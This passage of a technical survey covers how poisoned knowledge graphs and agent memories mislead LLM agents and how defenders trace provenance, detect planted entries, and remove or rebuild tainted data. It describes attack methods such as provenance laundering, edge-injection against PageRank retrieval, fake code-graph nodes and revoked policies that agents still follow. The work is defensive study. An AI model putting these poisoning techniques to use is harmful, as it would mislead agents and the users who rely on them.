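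Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose giving each entry in a code graph a signature that links its current state to a particular import, code change or administrative action. The falsified function would then have no valid link to a real event. They also suggest that every query result include who made the last change, when, and by what route. They built neither of these defenses. An attacker who controls the import pipeline could still obtain valid signatures for false entries.

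The system also has to act on the provenance it records. In the colour-code experiment described earlier, a model often used a record marked as unchecked. It is safer to have ordinary software apply provenance rules before the model sees a record than to rely on the model to respond to a label.

### How processing loses the source

GraphRAG systems rewrite the text they index, and the new text may no longer have a clear source. LightRAG, the system in He's experiment, merges information about an entity from several documents into one description. If an approved document gives the minimum width of an escape stair as 800 mm and a fake amendment gives 900 mm, the merged description can contain both. The manifest filter checked only passages, so the merged descriptions reached the model unchecked.

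The experiment on a genuine amendment shows how wide this gap was. For this test, He indexed the amendment but left it off the manifest, then looked for its wording in the prompts for 16 questions. The filter worked as designed, and the wording never appeared among the retrieved passages, but for 14 of the questions it did appear in the descriptions of entities and relations. Planted text reached the model in the same way. In the two attacked questions that He examined for this, the false claim came through a description in all six runs. Listing the source documents beside each description would help, but it would not show which document supplied which sentence. Checking documents before indexing avoids the problem, because an unapproved document then never contributes to a description.

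Worse, a summary in an agent's memory can attribute outside text to a more trusted source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow whenever someone sets up a monitor. The agent later condenses its notes and stores the recommendation as the user's own workflow. The summary contains no hidden command for a filter to catch, and it no longer mentions the web page. When six language models wrote summaries without instructions to track sources, they presented outside content as user history or something similarly trusted in 96% to 100% of the attack cases based on AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks.

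Their remedy is a rule that rewriting may never increase a claim's authority. If a claim *q* in a memory rests on observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, then

authority(*q*) ≤ min(authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*o*ₙ))

From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown sources, outside content, trusted tools, user history and facts that the user has confirmed. The software that runs the agent stores the level in a separate field that the summarising model cannot change. A memory taken from a web page therefore keeps the level of a web page even if it contains the words "confirmed by the user". Only a recorded event, such as the user pressing a confirmation button, can raise the level. Read literally, the formula also lets an attacker lower the authority of a true claim by repeating it on a web page. This would block some legitimate uses of the claim but would not make a falsehood more trusted.

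### Memories that keep the writer attached

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, examines the same loss of origin and describes two more ways it happens. A trusted tool can repeat text it received from an attacker, and several planted records can agree with each other and look like independent support. Louck's system labels each record by the channel it arrived through, such as the user's own messages or a web page, and never by its wording. A summary or tool result gets the lowest trust level among its inputs. Planted records that agree don't raise one another's level, because only independent trusted parties count as support.

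The tests covered eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and counted how often an attack led the agent to take a harmful action. Without a defence, attacks that disguised their origin succeeded in 68% of runs. A system that follows links from each record to its source cut this to 47%. Some attacks still succeeded because a summary can break such a link and a trusted tool can create a misleading one. With Louck's system, no attack succeeded in 192 runs for each of the three routes. The labels also survived in Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, because the monitoring software kept them outside Mem0.

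All of this depends on labeling records correctly at the start. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the false records sent through it are labeled as trusted too. Louck's system also controls only the agent's actions, so an untrusted memory can still influence what the agent tells the user.

A summary of a poisoned document can have a clean label, so a system may need to trace each record back to its original sources. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a memory shared by several agents. Its system followed each record back through every summary and message to its original sources, and reduced the record's score if any of them was untrusted. In tasks with a poisoned source, the agents took a forbidden action in 36% of cases when the software checked only each record's own label, and in none with MAP-Graph. The rate was 31% with an ordinary shared memory that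 had no provenance, so checking labels alone did not help in these tasks.

The comparison used 2,700 artificial tasks, mostly with one small model, and ran each version once. The trust labels came from the benchmark, so the comparison does not show what happens when some are wrong. The large gap is still good evidence for tracing a summary back to its sources.

### Why a lower ranking is not enough

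A memory system can also use provenance to rank untrusted records lower without excluding them. Aegis, the memory system that accepted all 360 false records, does this by default. It stores records in a flat list, with no graph connecting them. It scores each record by adding weighted scores for similarity to the question and trustworthiness of the channel, along with some smaller terms.

Karunanidhi added three false records for each of 120 questions to this memory, and these records made up 1.2% of its contents. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. With the provenance weighting at its default strength, accuracy was 31.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with no defence.

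The arithmetic explains why. Let *w*ₛ be the weight on similarity and *w*ₜ the weight on trust. The trust scores of ordinary and untrusted records differ by 0.7, so an untrusted record still ranks higher if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this is 0.175. The false records were 0.32 more similar to the question than the true ones because they reused its wording.

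Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the required advantage to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But the ranking then excluded almost all untrusted records. When Karunanidhi labeled the true evidence untrusted and planted no poisoned records, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because none of that evidence reached the model. Much of what an agent learns from the web would also be labeled untrusted.

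Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well in this kind of formula. This is plausible, because any penalty large enough to outweigh the attacker's choice of words will also bury many honest records, but the experiments tried only two settings and don't establish it. The suggested alternative is to limit the share of retrieved records that come from untrusted channels. Nobody has tested this on this memory, and a single false record within the limit might still mislead the model.

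### When trusted records arrive for the wrong reason

The systems described so far check the records an agent reads, but in a graph, someone can also influence which records it reads. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must pay whichever of two authors was born first. A second agent that shares the memory adds six edges and no records. The edges bring an unrelated passage from a trusted writer into the results, and the first agent pays the wrong author. Checking the returned records doesn't reveal the problem, because every passage the agent read was genuine and came from a trusted writer.

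The main target was HippoRAG 2, which selects records using personalised PageRank, which models a walker who starts at the entities named in the question and follows edges at random. At each step, the walker has a fixed chance α of jumping back to the start. Records where the walker spends the most time score highest, and the system returns the top five. By adding an edge from one of the starting entities, an attacker can divert some of the walker's time to wherever they choose.

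Fei and colleagues can predict from the untouched graph whether this will change the results. For new edges of weight *W* from the starting entities *s* to a chosen record, the diverted score is approximately

κ(*W*) = (1 − α) × Σₛ π(*s*) × *W* / (*W* + str(*s*))

Here π(*s*) is the entity's score before the attack and str(*s*) is the total weight of its existing edges. The chosen record enters the results if κ(*W*) is larger than the gap between its score and that of the last record returned. In one example the gap was 0.00076 and five new edges diverted 0.00079, just enough to bring a wrong record in at fifth place. The researchers also recorded predictions for a new graph before attacking it. Given one query that the attack affected and one that it did not, the predictions ranked the affected query higher about 99% of the time.

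Selection integrity is the property that such an attack violates. Let *G* be the graph before a writer's change and *G′* the graph after it, and let *A* be the set of the writer's own records that the change touches. A memory has selection integrity if, for some constant *c*, every change satisfies

total change in other people's scores ≤ *c* × (score of *A* in *G* + score of *A* in *G′*)

A writer can therefore influence the selection only to the extent that their own records score well. The six edges in the payment example touch none of the writer's records, so the right-hand side is zero and the edges should have no effect.

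The own-records rule enforces this. When the system searches on behalf of one user, it counts another writer's edge only if at least one end of the edge is a record by that same writer. Two other restrictions stop writers from using text to get around the rule. A record cannot pass on to its neighbours the part of its score that comes from matching the question, and extra passages that mention the user's entities cannot dilute the weight of the user's own passages. Fei and colleagues prove that PageRank with this rule meets the criterion with *c* = 2/α. The rule needs a known writer for every edge, which is another reason to keep provenance through extraction and merging. The rule added 2% to 3% to the response time.

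They tested the rule with 694 questions about long conversations between two people. More than half of the questions needed something the other person had said, so ignoring that person hurt retrieval. The table shows the share of needed records that the system retrieved without an attack, and how often it retrieved at least one correct record when the attacker's edges promoted a wrong one.

| Defence | Needed records retrieved, no attack | At least one correct record, under attack |
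|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse everything the other person writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Keep the other person's records but remove their edges | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Drop results within two steps of a suspect edge | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

Dropping results near suspect edges did worse than having no defence, because the attacker can choose to end edges beside the user's own correct records. The own-records rule did about as well as deleting exactly the attacker's edges, which a real defender would not know how to identify.

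The harm to the agent's final answers varied widely. On HippoRAG 2, this attack reduced accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, and in a separate test it misdirected 22 of 499 payments that the agent would otherwise have got right. Graphiti was much more vulnerable in an optional mode that ranks facts by how often people have mentioned them. Resubmitting a few of the user's own true facts pushed the relevant fact out of the results and made the agent get 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong. The researchers chose questions on which this attack could work, so the figure is not an overall error rate. With the rule in place, the agent got only one of the 66 answers wrong and misdirected none of the payments.

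Fei and colleagues examined ten selection methods in widely used systems and found that five had this weakness. LightRAG's local search did not, because extra edges cannot change which passages it picks, but its merged descriptions still let unapproved text through.

Under this rule, a writer can still attach thousands of records to the entities in a question and take up so much of the walker's time that the correct record drops out of the results. In the conversation memory, this could affect at most 9.7% of questions, and on most of those the attacker's records appeared in the results, where a check on writers could catch them. The guarantee applies to each writer separately, so someone with many accounts gets an allowance for each. The rule also does not stop a writer from adding a false record under their own name.

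## Finding and removing false entries

None of these controls keeps out every false entry, so the defender also has to search for those already in the source. The search is difficult mainly because there are so few false entries.

### Why most alarms are false

In the attack on the code graph, researchers planted 19 nodes among about 42 million. A detector that caught all 19 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the genuine nodes would raise about 42,000 false alarms, so only about one in 2,200 alarms would be real. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 3,500 hours to check them all.

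More generally, let a source contain *N* entries, of which *n* are planted. If a detector catches a share *r* of the planted entries and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = *rn* / (*rn* + *f*(*N* − *n*))

For half of its alarms in the code graph to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one genuine node in 2.2 million. Checking fewer entries is usually easier than making a detector that accurate. The first row of the table repeats the calculation above, and the other rows apply the same detector to smaller sets with invented sizes.

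| What the detector checks | Entries | Planted among them | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole graph | 42 million | 19 | 42,000 | 0.05% |
| Entries changed in the past day | 100,000 | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Security-related entries among those | 5,000 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Entries that agents are about to use that day | 20,000 | 3 | 20 | 13% |

Each restriction has a drawback. The second row applies only if the attacker struck within the past day, and "changed" has to include edits to old nodes, or the check would miss a false security review attached to a real function. The third row leaves nine planted nodes unchecked. Checking entries just before use focuses on those that can do harm, but the software should store each verdict until the entry changes. If it rechecked every entry each time, 10,000 lookups a day, each returning 50 entries, would produce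 500 false alarms instead of 20.

### Signals that a detector can use

The detectors that need the least computation apply rules about form, such as that a person's spouse must be a person. Many of the violations they flag have nothing to do with attacks. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) cites an estimate that over a million Wikidata statements lack a qualifier that Wikidata's rules require, and most of these are presumably honest omissions. A careful attacker can also avoid detection by following the rules. The attack in *LogicPoison* (2026) swaps entities only for others of the same type, so a rule about types would not catch it.

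Outlier detectors look for entries with unusual text or connections. Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, tried to detect poisoned passages by their perplexity. The filter did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54 on one set of questions and 0.64 on another. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider embedding-based defences inapplicable to their attack, because the agent's query reads the graph directly. A defender could still scan the stored graph for odd-looking nodes, but nodes that copy their neighbours' names and connections would probably go undetected. Wikidata's vandalism classifiers have a related weakness, because they were trained on edits that people had already caught.

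A write log instead shows how an entry got into the source. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest flagging three things:

- nodes that someone created in an interactive session when an import job normally creates them
- changes to security-related properties outside a known repair
- writes at unusual times or by unusual accounts

They expect that a record of each node's creator would have exposed all five of their attacks that added nodes, but they did not test this. Logs help much less when a false entry arrives by the normal route, such as a supplier's feed or a poisoned page that the crawler collects. An agent may also read the entry before anyone reviews the log.

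The best way to check a code graph is to compare it with the code. Software can rebuild the list of functions from the version of the repository that the import used, then flag any function that appears only in the graph. This should expose the fake sanitiser with few false alarms. Properties are harder to check, because one such as "reviewed by the security team" may not appear anywhere in the code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose looking for a matching code change or work item whenever such a property changes, but they have not tested this idea either. To get past these checks, an attacker would also have to plant matching evidence in the reviewed repository.

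### Checking statements against documents

Many facts have no single primary source, so Adam and Kliegr had a language model look for support in ordinary documents. They gave it one triple and one passage, and asked whether the passage proved the triple directly, gave some indication that it was true, or did not support it. Only the first answer counted as confirmation. They tested Llama 3 70B on 1,719 true biomedical statements and 1,719 false ones, made by replacing a true statement's object with another of the same type. Precision was 88% and recall was 44%.

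These figures measure how well the method confirms true statements, not how well it catches false ones. The model declined to confirm 94% of the false statements, but also 56% of the true ones. If one statement in 1,000 were false, a defender who investigated every unconfirmed statement would have to check more than 550 of every 1,000. The model often failed to confirm a true statement because the passage used a slightly different name for something. It also confirmed some false ones because the passage supported part of the triple.

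Adam and Kliegr used the method on Wikidata only as a demonstration. A query found 53 statements about the former Czech president Václav Havel that lacked a required reference. In the case they describe in detail, the software took about 15 seconds to search the web and find two pages confirming that Havel had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. At that speed, checking Wikidata's roughly 1.5 billion statements one after another would take about 700 years, so the defender would still have to choose which ones to check.

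A current model would probably do better than Llama 3, but it could still confirm a planted statement using a page the attacker wrote or one that copied the statement from Wikidata. Adam and Kliegr tested random substitutions rather than deliberate deception.

### Repairing the evidence for one question

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues built a defence for GraphRAG called HoG-GRAG, which checks only the part of the graph retrieved for a question. It splits the question into steps and has a small model list every answer that the retrieved material supports for each step. It raises an alarm if any step has no answer or more than one. For example, if a false edge links Stuxnet to a second technique, the step for identifying Stuxnet's technique has two answers.

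To repair the evidence, the software follows one answer at each step and sets the others aside. When a step has no answer, the software searches the full graph. If that fails, it goes back and tries one of the answers it set aside. The model that writes the final reply then receives only the evidence along the path that worked.

The researchers tested this on 300 poisoned questions from each of two sets, using an attack modelled on GRAGPoison. They chose questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table's third column gives the reported recovery rates. These rates correspond to whole numbers of questions only if they exclude the poisoned questions that the detector missed, so the fourth column recalculates them for all 300.

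| System and questions | Poisoned questions flagged | Flagged questions corrected | All poisoned questions corrected | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 7.7% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 6.3% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3% | 69.8% | 54.0% | 9.3% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7% | 61.3% | 43.3% | 8.0% |

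That is still a large improvement over rewording the question or letting the model use its own knowledge, either of which left the attack succeeding on at least 90% of questions. The false alarms do little harm, because the system still answered 98% to 99% of the clean questions correctly after any repairs. The defense adds three or four model calls per question.

HoG-GRAG misses an attack that leaves exactly one answer at every step. For a question about which conference a former basketball player's college team competes in, the retrieved material contained only the planted conference, so nothing looked inconsistent. An attacker who knew the defence could aim for this result, but the researchers did not test this. Their repair method also depends on the true edges still being in the graph, which may not be the case where attackers can delete them. The researchers tested only two-step questions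 and gave the software a ready-made breakdown of each question.

Another defence trains the model to cope with a damaged graph. *DMI-RAG*, a 2026 poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, describes two kinds of training that run together. One teaches the model to prefer answers based on a clean graph over those based on a corrupted one. The other teaches it to treat harmless variations of a graph as similar and damaging ones as different. As the model improves, a second model keeps producing more deceptive corruptions.

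The researchers altered up to 30% of the edges in a graph drawn from Wikidata, split equally among additions, deletions and changed relations. At 30%, their 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA fell from 46.2% to 39.8%. The best competing method fell from 43.1% to 30.2%, and an ordinarily trained model from 38.2% to 19.5%. Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and answers took 38% longer. Altering 30% of a graph is very different from adding three well-placed nodes to 42 million, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would handle a small targeted attack.

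DMI-RAG's developers tested it in three scenarios where attackers knew the defence. They report that it still detected the corruptions, because changes that got past one part of the training showed up in the other. But they don't report answer accuracy for these scenarios, which a defender would need to know.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its entries

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the defender has to find the entries that caused it. This is easiest if the agent's software logs every query with its results. In the sanitiser case, the log would contain a query and a short chain of functions, which the defender could look up in the source code.

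If several false passages support the same answer, removing one lets similarity search retrieve the next. The system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore retrieves passages for the question, identifies those responsible for the error, and repeats this until no poisoned passage remains among the top results. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) instead gives each candidate passage a responsibility score and adjusts the cut-off for each case. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to locate the exact characters in the passage that caused the error. All three systems start from an answer that someone already knows is wrong, so they cannot find a falsehood that nobody has noticed.

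The returned records may also all be genuine, as in Fei and colleagues' payment attack, which worked by adding edges. The defender can trace such an attack by rerunning the search without the suspect writer's edges and checking whether it returns different records.

### Quarantining entries and finding the rest

The defender should quarantine a suspect entry before fully investigating it. This means moving the entry where agents' queries cannot reach it, while keeping its contents and history as evidence. The defender should quarantine only the suspect entries, because removing everything near a suspect edge can hide more true records than the attack did.

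*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends quarantine to everything derived from a bad record. The system first withdraws the record and every summary, cached result and learned procedure that depends on it. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and tests each replacement. It puts a replacement into use only if the replacement passes and everything that replacement depends on has also been repaired.

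A planted entry is usually one of several. The defender can search the write log for everything else from the same account, session, import job or source document, including changes to existing entries and deletions of true ones. If several people share a login, the search has to cover every write made under that login. The defender also has to close the route the attacker used, or the next import or crawl may bring the same entry back.

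### Rebuilding what came from a false entry

Deleting the original entry is often not enough, because software may have copied its content into other stored material.

| Derived material | What to do |
|---|---|
| Text chunks and their embeddings | Delete both |
| Extracted entities and relations | Delete those with no other source |
| Merged descriptions | Write them again from the remaining passages |
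| Community summaries | Keep them out of searches until the system has regenerated them |
| Caches | Clear stored extractions, embeddings and answers |
| Agent memories | Withdraw every summary, fact or procedure based on the entry, then rebuild |

Many GraphRAG tools cannot cleanly remove a document. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source frameworks and found that only five could delete a document. None documented or tested whether the result matched a graph that had never contained the document. After a deletion, a system that merges descriptions must use a language model to rewrite the affected ones. LightRAG needed 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours to delete 10% of a collection.

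Allu's own system, Lightfoot, took 14 seconds for an equivalent deletion and made no model calls. It keeps each passage's extracted facts and descriptions separate, and computes the rest of the graph from them by fixed rules. Deleting a set of documents leaves exactly the graph that would have been built without them, which Allu confirmed by comparing the result with a fresh index. The drawback is that the graph cannot contain descriptions that a model has merged from several passages.

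Deletion can leave small traces even in a system that tracks sources. HippoRAG 2 links each name to a limited number of similar names. When a deletion removes one of them, the next most similar name does not take its place. On a collection with many near-identical names, this left the graph with 565 fewer edges than a full rebuild.

*Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory that lists the conversations supporting each relation. When someone deletes a conversation, the system removes it from those lists and deletes any relation whose list is now empty. This is sensible for honest data, but a false relation survives if the attacker planted it in two conversations and the defender has found only one. Stashbird also withholds outdated community summaries until it has regenerated them. *post-graph-rag* (2026) adds that a new index must clear the old communities first, or they will continue to describe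 a graph that no longer exists.

### False claims in an agent's memories

Most evidence on deletion from agent memory comes from privacy research, which aims to make an agent forget something true, but the mechanism is the same for a planted falsehood. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the software copy it into a summary, and deleted the original message. A small model still revealed the code in about two thirds of cases, but never in matched tests where it had not received the code. When the software removed or rebuilt every summary based on the message, the model no longer revealed the code.

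This worked because the software had a complete record of each summary's sources. Without such a record, a defender might search for and delete memories that resemble the false entry. *MemCut* (2026) found that after this kind of clean-up in three memory systems, 48% to 86% of the deleted facts could still be recovered from other entries.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, propose a strict rule for recording sources: everything in the model's prompt when it writes a memory counts as a source of that memory. This catches influences that nobody could identify from the wording, but it also discards many harmless memories. If a share *p* of messages has to go, a memory written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

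(1 − *p*)^*f*

In tests by Ameur and colleagues, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Writing memories from small batches therefore makes a later clean-up much less destructive. They also found that when Mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. A copy there or in a backup does not reach the agent by itself, but restoring it would bring the falsehood back.

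Current memory systems seem to handle this kind of repair poorly. In the MemoRepair experiments, six systems left 70% to 94% of the affected material available after someone deleted, corrected or invalidated its source. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design, because the researchers gave it a complete record of every dependency. After a deletion, it could restore only 22% of the potentially repairable items in one test and 5% in the other, so a thorough clean-up may remove much of what the agent had learned.

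### Revoked records that agents still follow

Some systems mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it for the history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether this stops agents from using the record. They gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement in nine scenarios. In one, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new policy prohibited this. They then asked an ordinary question and let an agent act on the results.

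Graphiti, with its default settings, returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above the current one. Mem0 did the same when an option that includes expired records was switched on. Across nine models, agents using these two systems took the prohibited action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The model received both policies without their status, so its input did not show which one was valid.

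| Defence | Prohibited actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Exclude revoked records from the search | 0% |

The filter works only if the system has recorded the revocation and lets other software read it. When the policy change came as ordinary text, Mem0 and two other systems never marked the old policy as revoked, and Graphiti did so in four of nine test scenarios. Zep marked it in six but did not expose the mark to applications, so they could not use it to filter.

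Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that also compares the returned facts and, when two conflict, withholds the older one. On Mem0, with the change supplied as text, it prevented every prohibited action. On Zep, it reduced prohibited actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. It also withheld some current facts on several systems. An early version inferred which fact was newer from the order of the search results. On a system that supplied no dates, this version hid the current policy and raised the rate of prohibited actions from 0% to 100%.

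A planted entry that someone has only marked as invalid could still mislead an agent, as genuine but expired policies have done. After a clean-up, the defender should run ordinary queries through the agent's tools to confirm that they no longer return the entry.

An agent may have acted on a false entry before anyone finds it. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that tracks which actions depended on each record. When someone revokes a record, the system calls for reversible actions to be undone and logs the others as permanent effects. If the agent has paid a refund because of a false eligibility record, for example, staff can use the log to identify which payment to try to recover.

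## Weighing sources that disagree

Until someone finds a planted entry, an agent may retrieve it alongside a true fact that contradicts it. The agent, or the software around it, then has to decide how much to believe each. In the sanitiser case, the code graph lists a function that cleans the input, but a search of the source code would not find it.

### Checking that the facts really conflict

Many contradictions have nothing to do with an attack. Dong and Naumann (2009), in *Data Fusion*, a tutorial on combining databases, list typing errors, wrong calculations and different spellings of the same name among the causes. In other cases both facts are correct but describe slightly different things:

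| What may differ | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The graph describes last week's code, and the search covers today's | Version numbers |
| Scope | One population figure covers a city, the other its whole region | Boundaries |
| Unit | One stair width is 800 mm, the other 80 cm | Converted values |
| Entity | Two functions in different repositories have the same name | Full paths or identifiers |
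| Definition | "Sanitised" means filtered in one database and security-reviewed in the other | Each database's documentation |

Some relations also allow several true values. A person has one date of birth but may have several children. A check for contradictions therefore misses some planted triples, such as the one that listed Italian as a language of Chile.

When sources conflict, an agent should not rely on the disputed text to explain why. KEPo's invented histories, for example, make a false claim look like a later development. A version number or a dated record from another source is better evidence that something has changed.

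### How possible poisoning changes the odds

Suppose the agent has no idea at first whether the application cleans its input, so the odds are even. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once some evidence arrives:

odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence | claim true) / *P*(evidence | claim false)

In this example, which uses illustrative probabilities, an honest graph returns "yes" with probability 0.95 if the application cleans the input and 0.05 if it does not. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 19. If the agent started at even odds, the odds become 19 to 1, and it should be 95% confident that the application cleans the input.

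Now let *q* be the probability that someone planted the entry, in which case the graph returns "yes" whatever the truth is:

*P*(yes | true) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.95

*P*(yes | false) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.05

If *q* is 0.10, these come to 0.955 and 0.145. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 6.6, and confidence falls from 95% to 87%. Almost all of the change comes from the second line, because a wrong "yes" is now nearly three times as likely. An attacker has little reason to plant a "yes" when the claim is true, but the ratio is still about 6.6 if they plant one only when the claim is false.

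A source code search is much stronger evidence. Suppose the probability that it finds no such function is 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. The odds that the claim is true become 6.6 × 0.02 / 0.95, or about 0.14, and confidence drops from 87% to 12%.

That result depends on how much of the code the search covers. If the search misses half of the repositories, the probability of finding nothing when the function exists rises to about 0.5, and confidence drops only to 78%. The agent in the published attack found nothing in the company's work records and dismissed the search as incomplete. That was reasonable, but it was also a reason to search somewhere more complete.

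*q* is the hardest number to choose. A defender can estimate the graph's ordinary error rate by checking a few hundred entries, but this would probably miss a rare attack. The share of planted nodes doesn't help much either, because an attacker concentrates on the questions that matter. In the attacked code graph, that share was almost zero. For a security question, it makes more sense to try several values. Before the code search, confidence is 94% if *q* is 0.01, 74% if it is 0.30 and 65% if it is 0.50.

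Making the graph more accurate cannot fully compensate, because the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/*q* even if an honest graph never made a mistake. With *q* at 0.10, the limit is 10, so an agent that starts from even odds can reach at most 91% confidence from this graph.

### Copies and shared write paths

Suppose the agent also reads a documentation page that contains the same "yes". If the page is independent of the graph and equally reliable, the agent can multiply by 6.6 again, which raises its confidence to 98%. But if software generated the page from the graph, the page would repeat the graph's "yes" whether the claim was true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the agent's confidence should stay at 87%.

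Two sources count as independent only if neither copies the other and no attacker can change both through the same write path. The table applies both conditions to the example. In the third row, two teams compiled their databases separately, but anyone with the shared login can alter both, so the databases do not count as independent.

| Where the second "yes" comes from | Confidence | Confidence after the code search |
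|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the graph | 87% | 12% |
| A source that copies the graph 80% of the time | 89% | 14% |
| A separate database behind the same login | 90% | 16% |
| An independent source | 98% | 48% |

Treating a copy as independent therefore does more harm than the first column shows. The agent would still be 48% confident after a search that should have lowered its confidence to 12%. Adding more databases behind the same login does not solve the problem, because the limit of 1/*q* applies to all of them together.

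### Estimating facts and reliability together

An agent that reads thousands of websites has no measured error rate for each one. Truth discovery methods estimate the reliability of the sources and the truth of their facts at the same time. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) introduced an early method called TruthFinder. Most of these methods repeat a simple loop:

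1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each disputed value is to be true.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it provides.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The methods differ in how they combine sources. TruthFinder calculates the probability that at least one of the sources supporting a value is right, and ignores sources that support other values. If three sources that are each right 60% of the time support a value, the result is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, however many others disagree. TruthFinder reduces this figure by a fixed factor because the sources may have copied each other.

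Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, count the opposing sources too. If a source has accuracy *A* and a question has *n* possible false answers, the source adds this much to the score of the value it supports:

ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*))

The probability of each value is proportional to *e* raised to its total score. The Google researchers illustrate this with Barack Obama's nationality. Four web pages give the United States and two give Kenya, which is false. If each page has an accuracy of 60% and there are ten possible false answers, each page multiplies the odds by 15. The United States gets a probability of 99.5%.

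Their main addition was to separate a page's mistakes from those of the software that extracts facts from it. In the same example, five extraction programs read the pages, and some misread them. Counting each program's reading of each page as a separate source gives 12 votes for the United States and 12 for Kenya. The method identifies the unreliable programs and recovers the real count, which is four pages for the United States and two for Kenya. Extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages, so a system that confused the two would rate many accurate websites as unreliable. The same distinction matters in GraphRAG, where a false edge may come from the model that built the graph rather than from the document.

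The team applied the method to 2.8 billion triples and estimated the accuracy of 119 million web pages. These estimates had almost no relation to PageRank, which measures a page's popularity through its links. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% of websites for popularity, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Popularity is therefore a poor basis for choosing between sources that disagree on a fact.

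### When the majority is one source copied

This kind of scoring assumes that sources are independent, so copying can make a falsehood look well supported. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the examples of Steve Jobs's premature obituary and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses a small example to show how to detect such copying. Five sources list where five computer scientists work, and only source 1 is right about all of them. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added an error of its own.

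| Researcher | Source 1 (all correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS | MIT |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc (wrong) |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | BEA (wrong) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |

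The majority is wrong about three of the five. TruthFinder also fails here and accepts everything in source 3.

Shared mistakes give the copying away. Two accurate sources will often agree on the truth, but they have little reason to make the same mistake independently. Let ε be the rate at which independent sources make errors, *n* the number of possible false values and *c* the share of its values that a copier copies. Each fact that two sources both cover then changes the odds that one copied the other:

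- Sharing a true value multiplies the odds by 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − ε).
- Sharing a false value multiplies them by 1 − *c* + *cn*/ε.
- Giving different values multiplies them by 1 − *c*.

With ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, the three factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2. Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 94,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two, which cuts the odds to about 7% of what they were.

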